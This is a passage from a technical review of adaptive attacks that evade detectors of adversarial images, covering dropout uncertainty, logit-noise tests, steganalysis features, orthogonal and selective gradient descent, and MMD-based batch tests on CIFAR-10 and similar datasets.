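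Their second attack dropped U altogether. They drew K versions of the network, each with a different fixed set of units switched off, and added up the ordinary misclassification losses:

ℓ′(x′) = Σ_j ℓ_j(x′)

Here ℓ_j is the loss computed from the logits of version j. If every version in a large enough sample gives an image the target label, new random versions will almost certainly do so too, and U will be small. This attack fooled both the classifier and the detector 98% of the time. It lowered U indirectly, through an objective that was much easier to optimise than U itself.

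Evading the detector required much more distortion, though. Mean distortion reached 3.68 on MNIST, near the level people can see. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold to 1.1, which Carlini and Wagner judged imperceptible.

| What the detector does | Images | Distortion without it | Distortion with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates density in feature space | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Measures uncertainty under dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
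| Measures uncertainty under dropout | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Separate network on the pixels | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Classifier retrained with an "adversarial" class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Network on the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |

These are mean L2 distortions from Carlini and Wagner's attacks. They considered dropout the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken, and they thought randomisation was the most promising direction for further work.

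Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found evidence against that hope in *Attacking Bayes*, which tested dropout and three other ways of estimating a network's uncertainty, including a slow method that researchers treat as the gold standard. Detection failed with all four, even when the attack targeted only the classifier's accuracy and ignored the detector. Feng and colleagues also examined the code behind earlier reports that such networks resist attack. The favourable results came from implementation errors and disappeared once they fixed the code.

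Dropout had caught 95% of ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10, yet an attack not designed to evade the detector could still beat it, perhaps because of how far past the decision boundary it went. The Carlini-Wagner attack stops close to the boundary, where random changes to the network easily change its answer. Feinman and colleagues had also tried an attack that went well beyond the boundary, and uncertainty was higher than for the original image in only 4% of the resulting CIFAR-10 images. The density estimate fell for 99% of the same images, which is a good argument for using both scores together, as Feinman and colleagues did. Carlini and Wagner attacked the two scores one at a time.

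An attacker can also explicitly require both a wrong classification and low uncertainty. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) describes an earlier attack that raises the network's confidence in the wrong class above 95% while keeping the uncertainty no higher than that of the original input.

### Attacks without the detector's parameters

All these attacks assume a fully informed attacker. Carlini and Wagner repeated several of them for a limited-knowledge attacker, who has to work from a substitute.

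In the test against the density detector, the defender used 95% of the training data and the attacker built a separate density estimate from the remaining 5%. The attack worked as well as the fully informed version, at the same distortion. This is not very surprising, because the fully informed version had worked with only 100 training images.

When the classifier was retrained with an "adversarial" class, it and the detector were one network, so the attacker lacked the parameters of both. Attacks built on a substitute network succeeded 98% of the time, with a mean distortion of 5.3. The same procedure needed 5.1 against an undefended classifier, so nearly all the extra distortion came from not knowing the network rather than from the detector. When the attacker knew the classifier, attacks on the detector that reads inner layers transferred 84% of the time, or 98% of the time with 28% more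 distortion.

Dropout again behaved differently. Adversarial images made for one network also fooled a second, trained on different data, 90% of the time, and raising the mean distortion from 3.68 to 4.23 increased this to 98%. An image that fools a network whichever units are randomly dropped tends to fool other networks too. Carlini and Wagner count this in the defence's favour, because it is nearly as hard to attack for someone who knows everything about it as for someone who has never seen the parameters.

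### Imitating natural logits

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, put the randomness in the input instead of the network. Their test adds noise to an image and watches how the logits move. Let y be the predicted label and i any other label. The statistic is the average change in the gap between their logits when noise δ is added:

E[ Z_i(x + δ) − Z_y(x + δ) ] − ( Z_i(x) − Z_y(x) )

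The detector standardises this number for each pair of labels, using its mean and standard deviation on natural images, and flags the image if the result exceeds a threshold for any i. Noise has little systematic effect on the logits of a natural image. But Roth and colleagues found that an adversarial image tends to sit in a narrow cone surrounded by the region of its true class, so noise pushes its logits back towards the true label. This shift is measurable, though usually too small to restore the correct label.

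Against ordinary projected gradient descent, the test detected 99% of adversarial images at about 1% false positives, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Roth and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that averaged the classification loss over 100 noisy copies of the image, the method that had defeated dropout. They reported that this worked better than sending gradients through the test itself. The test still caught 71.4% of these attacks at 4.5% false positives, so it appeared to resist adaptive attacks.

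Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, showed within the year that the averaging attack was the wrong one. Theirs makes the image's logits resemble those of a natural image. For each label t they computed two profiles from natural images that the network assigns to t: the average logits h_t, and the average logits under noise h′_t. The attack then minimises

α · ‖Z(x′) − h_t‖ + (1 − α) · ‖Z(x′ + δ) − h′_t‖

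with α set to 0.25. They kept the L∞ budget that Roth and colleagues had used, 8/255 per pixel value, and in every setting the attack fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time. At 5% false positives, the noise test caught at most 2.2% of these images, fewer than it would flag among natural ones. The averaging attack, in the same experiments, had left between 49% and 88% detected, depending on the amount of noise.

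Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, explain why averaging had failed. They rearrange the statistic into a sum of two parts:

E[ Z_i(x + δ) − Z_y(x + δ) ] + ( Z_y(x) − Z_i(x) )

The first part is large if noise often changes the predicted label, and the second is large if the network is very confident without noise. Suppose the predicted label of a natural image leads by 10 without noise and by 9 with it, so the statistic is 1. If the predicted label of an adversarial image leads by 40 without noise and by 25 with it, the statistic is 15, even though noise doesn't come close to changing the label. Averaging the loss over noisy copies makes the label stable but leaves the network overconfident, so the detector still flags the image. A minimum-distortion attack has the opposite problem, because it stops near the boundary, where confidence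 is low but noise easily changes the label.

Tramèr and colleagues' own attack picks one natural image from another class and makes the adversarial image match its logits. The attack always fooled the classifier, but the detector caught 17% of the images. A version of the detector with ten sources of noise caught only 10%, because it had to use looser thresholds to keep its false positives down. When they also averaged the matching loss over noise, detection fell to zero. The test might work better when the classifier has been trained on adversarial examples, because its logits are then hard to match, but they left that case open.

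Hosseini and colleagues tested whether a defender could learn to recognise the imitations. They trained a small network to separate natural from adversarial images, using the logits with and without noise. When trained on ordinary attacks, the network caught no more than 1.6% of the imitations at a 5% false positive rate. It caught 62.7% when trained on the imitations themselves, which shows that they still differed from natural images. An attack that aims every image at the average logits of a class tends to produce too little variety, and the detector may have picked up on this.

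The attacker responded by adding the new detector's loss to the objective, which cut detection to 1.7%. In each of the 25 rounds that followed, Hosseini and colleagues generated 1,000 new attacks against the current detector and trained it on them together with 1,000 natural images. The final detector caught 83.1% of the original imitations but only 2.9% of fresh attacks aimed at it. It had learned to recognise the earlier kind of imitation without becoming any harder to attack. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. Their experiment is strong evidence against this kind of detector, but it used one architecture and a fairly small training set, so it can't rule out every other logit-based detector.

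*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) keeps the underlying idea but replaces random noise with transformations trained to keep a network's outputs stable on natural images. The detector compares the change in the network's output with the change in its inner layers, and combines this with a second score based on how well small networks can reconstruct earlier layers from the last one. It standardises and then squares each score, which makes the test two-sided, so an attacker has to aim for the middle of the natural range.

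### Penalty terms as a routine test

Defenders now often run these attacks themselves. *USAD* (2026) tests its detector by maximising the classifier's loss minus the detection statistic, within a fixed budget. *GraphRectify* (2026) runs four gradient attacks, each with a term that rewards inputs that the detector labels clean.

Older statistics do very badly under such tests. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) attacked several detectors on CIFAR-10 by optimizing against their own scores. The AUC was 0.006 for a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, 0.019 for one based on "energy", a score computed from all the logits, and 0.027 for one based on the classifier's confidence. An AUC near zero means that adversarial images nearly always scored as more natural than natural ones. A two-sided threshold would catch such attacks, but not ones that stop when the score reaches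 the median, as Carlini and Wagner's does.

A more ambitious response is to change the networks so that a low score is harder to reach. *Towards Robust Detection* keeps the density detector but trains the classifier to spread its remaining probability evenly over the wrong labels. This confines natural images to thin regions of feature space, so the attacker has a smaller region to reach. With the same penalty as before, distortion rose from 1.26 to 3.89 on CIFAR-10 and from 17.12 to 31.59 on MNIST. (These figures are root-mean-square changes per pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255, so they can't be compared with those in the table.) The share of attacks that failed to reach the median density was 77% on MNIST but only 12% on CIFAR-10.

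*Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* describes the resulting images as visibly noisy, but such judgements are unreliable. Carlini and Wagner called the changes made by their dropout attack on CIFAR-10 imperceptible, yet those changes measure about 5 in the same units if the pixel values were on a scale of length one, as is common.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's own detector is a second copy of the classifier, called a verifier, which they train on attacks aimed at both networks. It flags an image when it assigns a low probability to the classifier's chosen label. Under an adaptive L∞ attack on CIFAR-10, it did far better than the older detectors, with an AUC of 0.79, but still caught only 38.8% of adversarial images at a threshold meant for 5% false positives. Without the training on adaptive attacks, the AUC fell to about 0.01.

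Detection on CIFAR-10 dropped to 2.7% against an L2 attack, which the verifier had not seen in training. Vashagh and Razavi-Far take this as evidence that the defence has limited ability to generalise to other kinds of perturbation. The budgets may also have contributed. The L2 attack could move an image by an L2 distance of up to 3.0, while an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows at most 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. On STL-10, the verifier caught 62% of L2 attacks. Images in that dataset are 96 pixels across, so at full size the same L∞ budget allows an L2 distance of about 5.2, which made the L2 attack the more tightly limited of the two.

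Penalizing the detector's score does not always produce an attack that is both effective and hard to detect. *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) studies attacks on a model that predicts future video frames before choosing an action. The detector measures how consistent the predicted frames are with what the model has learned. Adding the detector's score to the attacker's objective made the attack harder to detect but reduced the damage to the predictions from 0.279 to 0.064. *SpaNN* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for a detector of adversarial patches, which are conspicuous printed patterns that mislead a vision system. As the attacker put more weight on stealth, the attack lost effectiveness faster than the detector lost accuracy.

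Both works treat this as evidence that the detector is robust. They may be right that the attacker's two goals conflict, but the attack may also be weaker only because the attacker combined those goals badly. Roth and colleagues had similar grounds for confidence when their test still caught 71.4% of adaptive attacks, and a better loss function then reduced that rate to zero.

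## When fooling the classifier and passing the detector conflict

An attacker with a fixed perturbation budget usually tries to evade a detector by minimising a weighted sum:

L(x′) + λ · s(x′)

Here L is a classification loss that falls as the attacker's target label becomes more likely, s is the detector's test statistic, and λ is the weight on s. Such an attack can fail even when some input within the budget would both fool the classifier and pass the detector. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) found that it often far exceeds what one condition requires without meeting the other.

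Much of the difficulty comes from choosing the weight λ. Against an undefended classifier, projected gradient descent needs no weight, because it can clip any step that exceeds the perturbation limit. It cannot clip steps to satisfy a detector, because the set of inputs that a detector accepts has no simple shape. Some range of values for λ may work, but the attacker can calculate that range only after finding a solution.

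The right value of λ can also change during a single search. Suppose L is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and there are only two labels. The gradient of L with respect to the logits is proportional to one minus the target label's probability, so it is about 100 times smaller when that probability is 99% than when it is near zero. A λ that balances the two terms at the start therefore gives the detector far too much weight once the target label reaches 99%.

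If the gradients of the two terms point in opposite directions, the search settles where the weighted gradients cancel. With a large λ, the result may be an image that the detector accepts by a wide margin but the model still labels correctly. Bryniarski and colleagues use the term perturbation waste for when an attack uses perturbation budget on a condition it has already met. Carlini and Wagner's penalty term limits this waste because it becomes flat once the score reaches the attacker's target. But while both conditions are unmet, the attacker still has to decide how to weigh them.

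### Stepping on one condition at a time

The simpler of Bryniarski and colleagues' two remedies, selective gradient descent, drops λ. Each step follows the gradient of the classification loss alone until the model gives the target label, and then the gradient of the detector's score alone. If a step on the detector's score brings back the original label, the next step returns to the classification loss. As written, the rule keeps lowering the score even after the detector accepts the input, so the result can score lower than natural inputs do, and a detector with a two-sided threshold might catch it.

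Selective descent struggles when the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, because each step on one condition undoes progress on the other. The second remedy, orthogonal gradient descent, removes the part of each step that would disturb the other condition. Let a be the gradient of the classification loss and b the gradient of the detector's score. While the model still gives the wrong label for the attacker's purposes, the attack moves against

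a − ( (a · b) / (b · b) ) b

which is a minus its component along b. Once the model gives the target label, a and b swap places.

Take an image with only two pixels, and let a = (1, 0) and b = (−0.8, 0.6). A small step of size η against a lowers the classification loss by η but raises the detector's score by 0.8η. The dot product a · b is −0.8 and b has length 1, so the orthogonal direction is

(1, 0) + 0.8 · (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, 0.48)

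A step of size η against this direction lowers the classification loss by only 0.36η, but to a first approximation it leaves the detector's score unchanged. The attack has to use the gradient itself, not just the signs of its entries, because the signs here are (1, 1) and a step against (1, 1) would raise the detector's score again.

(Read in the usual notation, the formula that Bryniarski and colleagues print projects b onto a instead of a onto b. That would give (1.8, 0), a longer step in the original direction. Their text describes a step at right angles to the detector's gradient, as in the calculation above.)

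The weighted sum gives the same direction, (0.36, 0.48), when λ is 0.8. Orthogonal descent therefore amounts to a weighted sum that recalculates λ at every step to keep the other condition unchanged. This is a disadvantage when the two gradients agree. If b were (0.8, 0.6), a plain step against a would lower both the loss and the score, but the projected step would lower only the loss.

### A detector that counts pixel differences

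One of the four detectors that Bryniarski and colleagues attacked comes from steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in an image by slightly changing its pixels. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*, reasoned that adversarial perturbations disturb the relations between neighbouring pixels in much the same way. In its basic form, their detector uses only the image's pixels, so attacking it is a particularly direct test of whether an attacker can restore natural statistics.

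The detector uses a set of features called SPAM (for "subtractive pixel adjacency matrix"). It subtracts each pixel from its neighbour in one direction, for example from left to right:

A_(i,j) = X_(i,j) − X_(i,j+1)

It then asks how often one difference follows another. For the version with pairs, each entry of a table is a transition probability:

M_(x,y) = P( A_(i,j+1) = x, given that A_(i,j) = y )

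The table covers only differences from −3 to 3. In a patch of clear sky, a row of pixels might have the values 100, 100, 100, 100, so every difference is 0. If an attack changes the row to 101, 99, 100, 102, the differences become 2, −1 and −2. Many such changes move probability into table entries that are normally small.

Liu and colleagues used triplets of differences, which gives a table of 7³ = 343 probabilities for each direction. They averaged the tables for the four horizontal and vertical directions, and separately for the four diagonal ones, to get 686 features. An ensemble of linear classifiers, trained on natural images and on images from one known attack, used these features to decide whether an image was adversarial. On ImageNet photographs, it correctly identified 94% of images from a one-step attack that changed pixel values by up to 2 levels out of 255, and 95% of natural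 images. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, these figures fell to 68% and 70%.

Liu and colleagues believed their choice of features would protect the detector from informed attackers. They wrote in 2018 that such attacks "cannot be directly performed" because the detector is not a neural network. In a later version with the same title, Liu et al. (2019) called the attacks "hard to be directly performed".

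To fill in the table, the detector rounds each difference to a whole number and adds one to the matching entry. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves every count the same, but a large enough change makes a count jump by one. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so the attacker can't use it to decide how to change the pixels.

Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the count with a quantity that has a gradient the attack can use. For the entry (x, y), they find the places where the second difference lies between x and x + 1 and the first lies between y and y + 1. Each place adds the second difference divided by x, instead of 1. If x is 2 and the second difference is exactly 2, the contribution is 1, as in an ordinary count. If the second difference rises to 2.1, the contribution rises to 1.05.

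This approximation is crude. As printed, it divides by zero when x is 0, so an implementation needs an adjustment there. It also counts a difference of 2.9 entirely toward the entry for 2, although a slight increase would move it to the entry for 3. A smoother method would split each difference between the two nearest entries, so that 2.1 counted as 0.9 of a 2 and 0.1 of a 3. But the attacker needs only a gradient that points in a useful direction, and can check the result against the exact detector. A common version of this approach scores inputs with the exact statistic and uses the smooth substitute only for the gradient. Yun and colleagues did this when testing their own detector, which ranks each score against those of natural images, because the rank also changes in steps.

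The orthogonal attack, using gradients from the smooth counts, worked on the detector that counts exactly. With ε = 0.01, or about 2.5 levels out of 255, it made the classifier give the chosen label and passed the detector 98.8% of the time, with the detector set to a 5% false positive rate. With ε = 0.031, or 8 levels, it always succeeded. Bryniarski and colleagues put the best attack success rate achieved by the detector's designers at under 3%. That figure overstates the detector's strength, because in Liu and colleagues' earlier tests about 32% of ordinary Carlini-Wagner images got past SPAM, even with a threshold that flagged 30% of natural images.

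Bryniarski and colleagues found it hard to push an attacked image's score below that of its unaltered original, and the detector's AUC was almost exactly 0.5. Even with a threshold strict enough to flag half of all natural images, 54% of attacks succeeded at the smaller budget. These results are consistent with the attack returning each image to roughly its original score, which a two-sided threshold would not catch either.

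The experiment is strong evidence against these features, but weaker evidence that the published detector as a whole fails. Bryniarski and colleagues rewrote the detector's code and replaced its ensemble of linear classifiers with a small neural network, which is easier to attack with gradients. They also describe the version that uses pairs of differences, not triplets.

Bryniarski and colleagues left out the richer feature set that Liu and colleagues had also proposed, and considered its benefit marginal. Liu and colleagues' results suggest otherwise for strong attacks. The richer set recognised 91% of Carlini-Wagner images, compared with SPAM's 68%, and made fewer errors on natural images. Its 34,671 features come from counting the errors of 45 ways of predicting a pixel from its neighbours. Because these features are also counts, smooth approximations should be possible, but an attack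 would have to control far more of them at once. Even the simpler detector processed only about one image per second.

### Three detectors that look inside the network

The other three detectors depend on a network's internal features or outputs:

- The honeypot defence plants patterns during training that act as shortcuts to a label. An ordinary attack tends to find these shortcuts, and the detector recognises the neuron activity that they produce.
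- Dense-layer analysis trains a second network to recognise adversarial inputs from the activity in the classifier's fully connected layers.
- The sensitivity inconsistency detector compares the classifier with a second one that sees a transformed version of the image. It assumes that the two will disagree more about adversarial images, which tend to lie near sharply curved decision boundaries.

The table gives the success rates of both remedies on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false positive rate. An attack succeeded if it made the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong label and also passed the detector.

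| Detector | Designers' own test, ε = 0.01 | Orthogonal, ε = 0.01 | Selective, ε = 0.01 | Orthogonal, ε = 0.031 | Selective, ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Dense-layer analysis | at most 13% | 37.4% | 83.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | at most 9% | 93.1% | 91.1% | 100% | 100% |

The researchers who designed the honeypot defence and dense-layer analysis confirmed that the images evaded their detectors. The results at the larger budget leave little room for dispute. At the smaller budget, neither selective nor orthogonal descent is always better. Selective descent did more than twice as well against dense-layer analysis, but orthogonal descent did far better against the honeypot at a threshold with 50% false positives (93% versus 50.5%). Bryniarski and colleagues discourage applying the attack blindly.

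These comparisons are with the designers' earlier tests, not with a carefully tuned weighted sum, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from the new steps. Yun and colleagues compared the orthogonal attack with a weighted sum on their detector, at a budget of 8/255 and 5% false positives. The system still classified correctly or flagged 33.7% of the images after the orthogonal attack, but only 20.7% to 23.4% after the weighted sum, depending on λ. The weighted sum worked best with the largest of the three λ values they tried, so a still larger one might have done better, although the results varied considerably between runs. An attacker would benefit from trying all three methods and keeping any input that passes.

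### Can the conflict be complete?

If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the orthogonal step has length zero. More generally, if the cosine of the angle between them is c, the projection leaves √(1 − c²) of the original gradient's length. In the two-pixel example, c is −0.8, so 0.6 of the length remains.

Yun and colleagues measured the angle between the two gradients for 1,000 natural images and 1,000 successful attacks that ignored the detector. For the score based on reconstructing the network's earlier layers, the median cosine was −0.03 on the natural images, so the two goals were nearly independent at the start. On the successful attacks, the median was −0.76, and the cosine was negative in 99.8% of cases. This is a strong conflict, but removing the conflicting component still leaves about 65% of the gradient's length. If both gradients had the same length, the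 λ that keeps the detector's score constant would rise from 0.03 to 0.76, so the right weight can change substantially during a search. For the detector's other score, the median cosine on successful attacks was slightly positive, so there was little conflict.

To make the two goals directly opposed, a defender would need a detection score that rises whenever the attacker's classification loss falls. By the chain rule, the gradients of the score and the loss would then always point in opposite directions. But natural images of the target class also have a low loss for that label, and the detector has to accept them. The score therefore cannot depend on the loss alone, and has to distinguish images that belong to the class from images that an attacker has altered to be classified that way.

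When the gradients for fooling the classifier and passing the detector point in opposite directions, no small step from that input improves both. The attacker can still restart from another point within the budget or take a longer route. To rule out an attack, the defender must show that every misclassified input within the budget scores above the detector's threshold. Measuring the angle between the gradients at a few points cannot show this.

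In *Be Your Own Neighborhood*, He, Yang and colleagues (2022) tried to build a detector whose two tests place conflicting demands on an attacker. The system makes 50 altered copies of an image, for instance by rotating it or changing its colours, and uses a separate network to run the tests. The first checks whether the copies get the same label as the original, and the second checks whether their internal representations are similar to the original's. The researchers argue that an attacker needs a large perturbation to pass the first test and a small one to pass the second, so the gradients cancel.

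Their measurements show little cancelling. They report that the gradients for the two tests conflicted about half the time, with most figures between 48% and 56%. If this is the share of pixels where the gradients have opposite signs, as their illustration suggests, two unrelated gradients would give 50%. The orthogonal attack confirmed that the conflict was incomplete. At 5% false positives, the system still handled 88.4% of images correctly at ε = 0.01, but only 13.8% at ε = 8/255.

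Pairing the detector with a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples raised the last figure to 94.5%. Some improvement is plausible because an attacker who needs most of the budget to fool the classifier has less left for the detector, but an increase this large is suspicious. Similar pairings handled only 81% to 84% of images correctly against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that don't target the detector. An informed attacker could always use AutoAttack, so the true figure for a comparable pairing should be no higher. The orthogonal attack probably missed inputs that would have fooled the classifier and passed the detector.

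### Training the detector on the attack

A defender can try to produce a conflict through training instead of designing one by hand. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024) does this with RADAR, which trains only the detector and leaves the classifier unchanged. For each batch of natural images, RADAR runs the orthogonal attack against the classifier and the current detector, then updates the detector on the natural images and the new adversarial ones.

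Lapid and colleagues tested six network architectures on CIFAR-10, SVHN house numbers and 50 ImageNet classes, with perturbations of up to 16/255. Before RADAR, the detectors had an AUC of 1.00 against ordinary attacks, but the orthogonal attack still succeeded 84% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the other two datasets, at a 5% false positive rate. After RADAR, its average success rate was 1% on CIFAR-10 and zero on the others. Selective descent succeeded almost as rarely, although the detectors had not been trained on it.

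By contrast, Hosseini and colleagues' retraining left their logit detector no harder to attack. RADAR's detectors take the whole image as input and train on new attacks in every batch, so they get more information and more training than the logit detector did. But there are signs that the attack in the final test was too weak.

Lapid and colleagues report that attacks generally succeeded less often as the budget ε grew, which is the clearest sign that the attacks were weak. Every input allowed by a small budget is also allowed by a larger one, so a competent attacker cannot do worse with a larger budget. At some budgets, the orthogonal attack succeeded up to 17% of the time on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and the same detector must be at least that vulnerable at any larger budget. The attack's step size of 0.03 was also nearly half the budget of 16/255, which is coarse for a search that must both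 fool the classifier and pass the detector.

Lapid and colleagues also observed that the attacker's loss fell to zero within a few steps before RADAR, but levelled off at a much higher value after it. They take this as evidence of robustness. A search that gets stuck would produce the same curve, and their tests relied on gradient attacks, so the results do not show which explanation is right. A better test would use smaller steps, many random restarts and an attack that does not use gradients. Nobody appears to have retested RADAR independently.

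The nearest recent comparison is Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier, which was also trained on adaptive attacks. Of the L∞ attacks that fooled the classifier, an average of 57% also got past the verifier on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and 51% did on STL-10. The results were almost the same for two L∞ attack procedures that the verifier had not been trained on.

These figures are far worse than RADAR's, even though the L∞ budget was only 8/255. RADAR may be better because its design is different, but given its odd results at different budgets, it is at least as likely that the attack on it was weak.

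Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tried to make the training attacks look more natural by adding a term that pulled the classifier's internal activations towards the pattern typical of natural images in the target class. On CIFAR-10, the term improved the verifier's accuracy on natural images but raised the share of adaptive L∞ attacks that evaded the verifier from 51% to 57%.

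## Matching the distribution of a whole batch of inputs

A detector that tests inputs one at a time has to accept the occasional blurred or badly lit photograph. One that tests a whole batch can be stricter, because ordinary traffic would not contain a hundred such photographs in a row. To evade detection, the attacker has to reproduce the natural distribution of whatever the detector measures, which is harder than getting each score onto the right side of a threshold.

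### Measuring the difference between two samples

Batch detectors compare the incoming inputs with a reference set of natural ones, and most of them use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The calculation starts from a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two inputs. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, which the density detector also used:

k(x, y) = exp( −‖x − y‖² / b² )

Here b is the bandwidth, and two identical inputs have a similarity of 1. If natural inputs follow a distribution P and the batch follows a distribution Q, then

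MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x₁, x₂)] + E[k(y₁, y₂)] − 2 · E[k(x₁, y₁)]

where x₁ and x₂ are independent draws from P, and y₁ and y₂ are independent draws from Q. The first term is the average similarity of two natural inputs, the second is the average similarity of two inputs from the batch's distribution, and the third compares one of each.

Suppose the average similarity between two natural images is 0.6. For a natural batch, all three averages are 0.6, and the discrepancy is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 0. Now suppose the batch consists of copies of one ordinary image. Its average similarity to natural images may still be 0.6, but the copies have a similarity of 1 to each other, so the discrepancy is 0.6 + 1 − 1.2 = 0.4. With a Gaussian kernel, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

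A defender has samples, not distributions, and has to estimate the averages from the available pairs. The estimate for a natural batch therefore fluctuates around zero, and the defender needs to know how large a fluctuation is normal. A permutation test answers this without any model of natural images:

1. Compute the discrepancy between the reference set and the batch.
2. Pool all the inputs, shuffle them, deal them into two groups of the original sizes and compute the discrepancy again.
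3. Repeat the second step R times.

The p-value is the share of reshufflings with a discrepancy at least as large as the observed one, counting the original arrangement as one of them:

p = (1 + number of reshufflings at least as large) / (R + 1)

If 2 of 99 reshufflings match or exceed the observed value, p is 0.03, and a detector set for 5% false positives flags the batch. If both groups come from the same distribution, their labels are interchangeable, so the observed value is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The false positive rate is therefore at most 5%, whatever natural inputs look like, provided the reference set represents them.

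This guarantee applies to batches, so a service that receives a million natural inputs in batches of 50 would run 20,000 tests and get up to 1,000 false alarms. A stricter threshold needs more reshufflings (R), since p cannot fall below 1/(R + 1).

### From pixels to features

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, proposed using this test on adversarial inputs, on the premise that such inputs follow a different distribution from the training data. The MMD test is consistent, meaning its detection rate approaches 100% as the samples grow, whatever the difference between the distributions. A large enough sample of adversarial inputs should therefore always be detectable.

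Grosse and colleagues tried the test on handwritten digits, Android malware and medical data, with several attacks, including one that takes a single large gradient step and one that alters a few influential features. It detected batches of 10 to 100 adversarial inputs with statistical confidence, and 50 were often enough. A flagged batch shows that an attack is under way but not which inputs belong to it. To find the individual adversarial inputs, they retrained the classifier with an extra "adversarial" class. Attackers later evaded this defence with only about 10% more distortion.

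Consistency guarantees detection given enough samples, but the number needed grows as the two distributions get closer, and the attacker influences how close they are. Grosse and colleagues showed that 50 samples suffice only for existing attacks. They accept in a footnote that optimisation-based attacks defeat their approach, though these attacks need more computation.

Carlini and Wagner ran the same test against their minimum-distortion attack without adapting it to the test. With 100 adversarial MNIST digits, the p-value stayed above 0.05. On CIFAR-10, the test did not detect the attack even with all 10,000 test images. They concluded that statistical tests would need significant modification to detect adversarial examples.

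The small size of the changes helps to explain this result. The attack moves a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of about 0.2, while two unrelated photographs in that dataset are typically around 20 apart when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Shifting each image by 1% of that distance, in a different direction each time, hardly alters any of the similarities that MMD averages. But it considerably changes the activations in the network's later layers, since it changes the label.

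*Maximum Mean Discrepancy is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) attributes the earlier failure to how researchers had applied the test. They used a Gaussian kernel on pixels, which could not capture the relevant difference, and did not tune it for detection. They also used a test that assumed the inputs in a batch were independent of each other, which adversarial inputs may not be. The paper proposes SAMMD ("semantic-aware MMD"), which measures similarity in the last hidden layer of a trained network. SAMMD uses half of the available inputs to tune the kernel and the other half for the test, with a resampling method that allows for dependence between inputs.

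This restored detection. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with three standard methods, which almost always succeeded. SAMMD flagged every batch once the batch had 30 images from projected gradient descent, or 40 to 50 from the other two methods. SAMMD's designers had also reported that it withstood their own adaptive attack.

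### Optimising the batch as a set

Kaya and colleagues then built a stronger adaptive attack, the statistical indistinguishability attack. MMD is differentiable, so an attacker can minimise it directly. The attack starts from a set X₀ of natural images x_j and looks for a set Δ of perturbations δ_j that minimises

γ · Σ_i MMD_i(G, X₀ + Δ) + Σ_j L(x_j + δ_j, t_j)

G is a "guide set" of natural images, and MMD_i is the discrepancy between their features in layer i of the network and those of the altered images. L is the usual classification loss for the target label t_j. The weight γ sets the importance of making the altered images look natural.

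The attacker picks guide images that the network assigns to the target labels, in the same proportions as the targets. So a set of altered images that the network labels "horse" has to resemble real horses. The attack averages over three guide sets to avoid fitting the peculiarities of one sample.

To lower the MMD, the search must make each altered image more similar to the guide images but less similar to the other altered images. The second requirement spreads the altered images out. Carlini and Wagner's penalty against the density detector only pulled adversarial images toward dense regions, so they could all gather at the same spot.

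Kaya and colleagues minimised the sum by projected gradient descent, with an L∞ budget of 0.03 (just under 8/255). They ran 200 steps on 250 images at a time. Each step took 30% to 40% longer than in an ordinary attack. Producing 1,000 images took about ten minutes on one graphics card, compared with a minute and a half for an ordinary attack that ran only 50 steps.

### Matching every layer

The first version of Kaya and colleagues' attack matched only the last hidden layer, which is the one SAMMD uses. SAMMD's detection rate fell to 1% with 100 test images. But they also built detectors that apply MMD to other layers, and at every layer up to the fourteenth, these still detected between 80% and 100% of the batches.

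When the attack targeted the fifth layer instead, detection there dropped to 3%, but detection at the fourteenth layer still succeeded every time. Attacks on the eighth layer, however, also worked at the eleventh, which processes the image at the same resolution and probably extracts similar features.

The full attack therefore adds up the discrepancies of all the layers, with equal weights. Now 97% of the images received their target labels, and no layer's detector flagged more than 3% of batches of 100. The attacker can trade one goal against the other through γ, as these results for SAMMD on CIFAR-10 show:

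| Weight γ on looking natural | Images given the target label | Batches of 300 that SAMMD detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 32 | 97% | 6% |
| 128 | 58% | 0.3% |

SAMMD was set to flag up to 5% of natural batches, so with γ at 32 it did barely better than chance, and the attack lost only 3% of its successes. Raising γ to 128 lost the attack many more successes and reduced detection only slightly further. The resulting detection rate of 0.3% is also suspicious, because it is well below the false positive rate. The force that spreads the images apart may distribute them more evenly than independent natural images would be. A defender could look for batches that match the reference set too well, though the attacker could presumably avoid that with a slightly lower weight.

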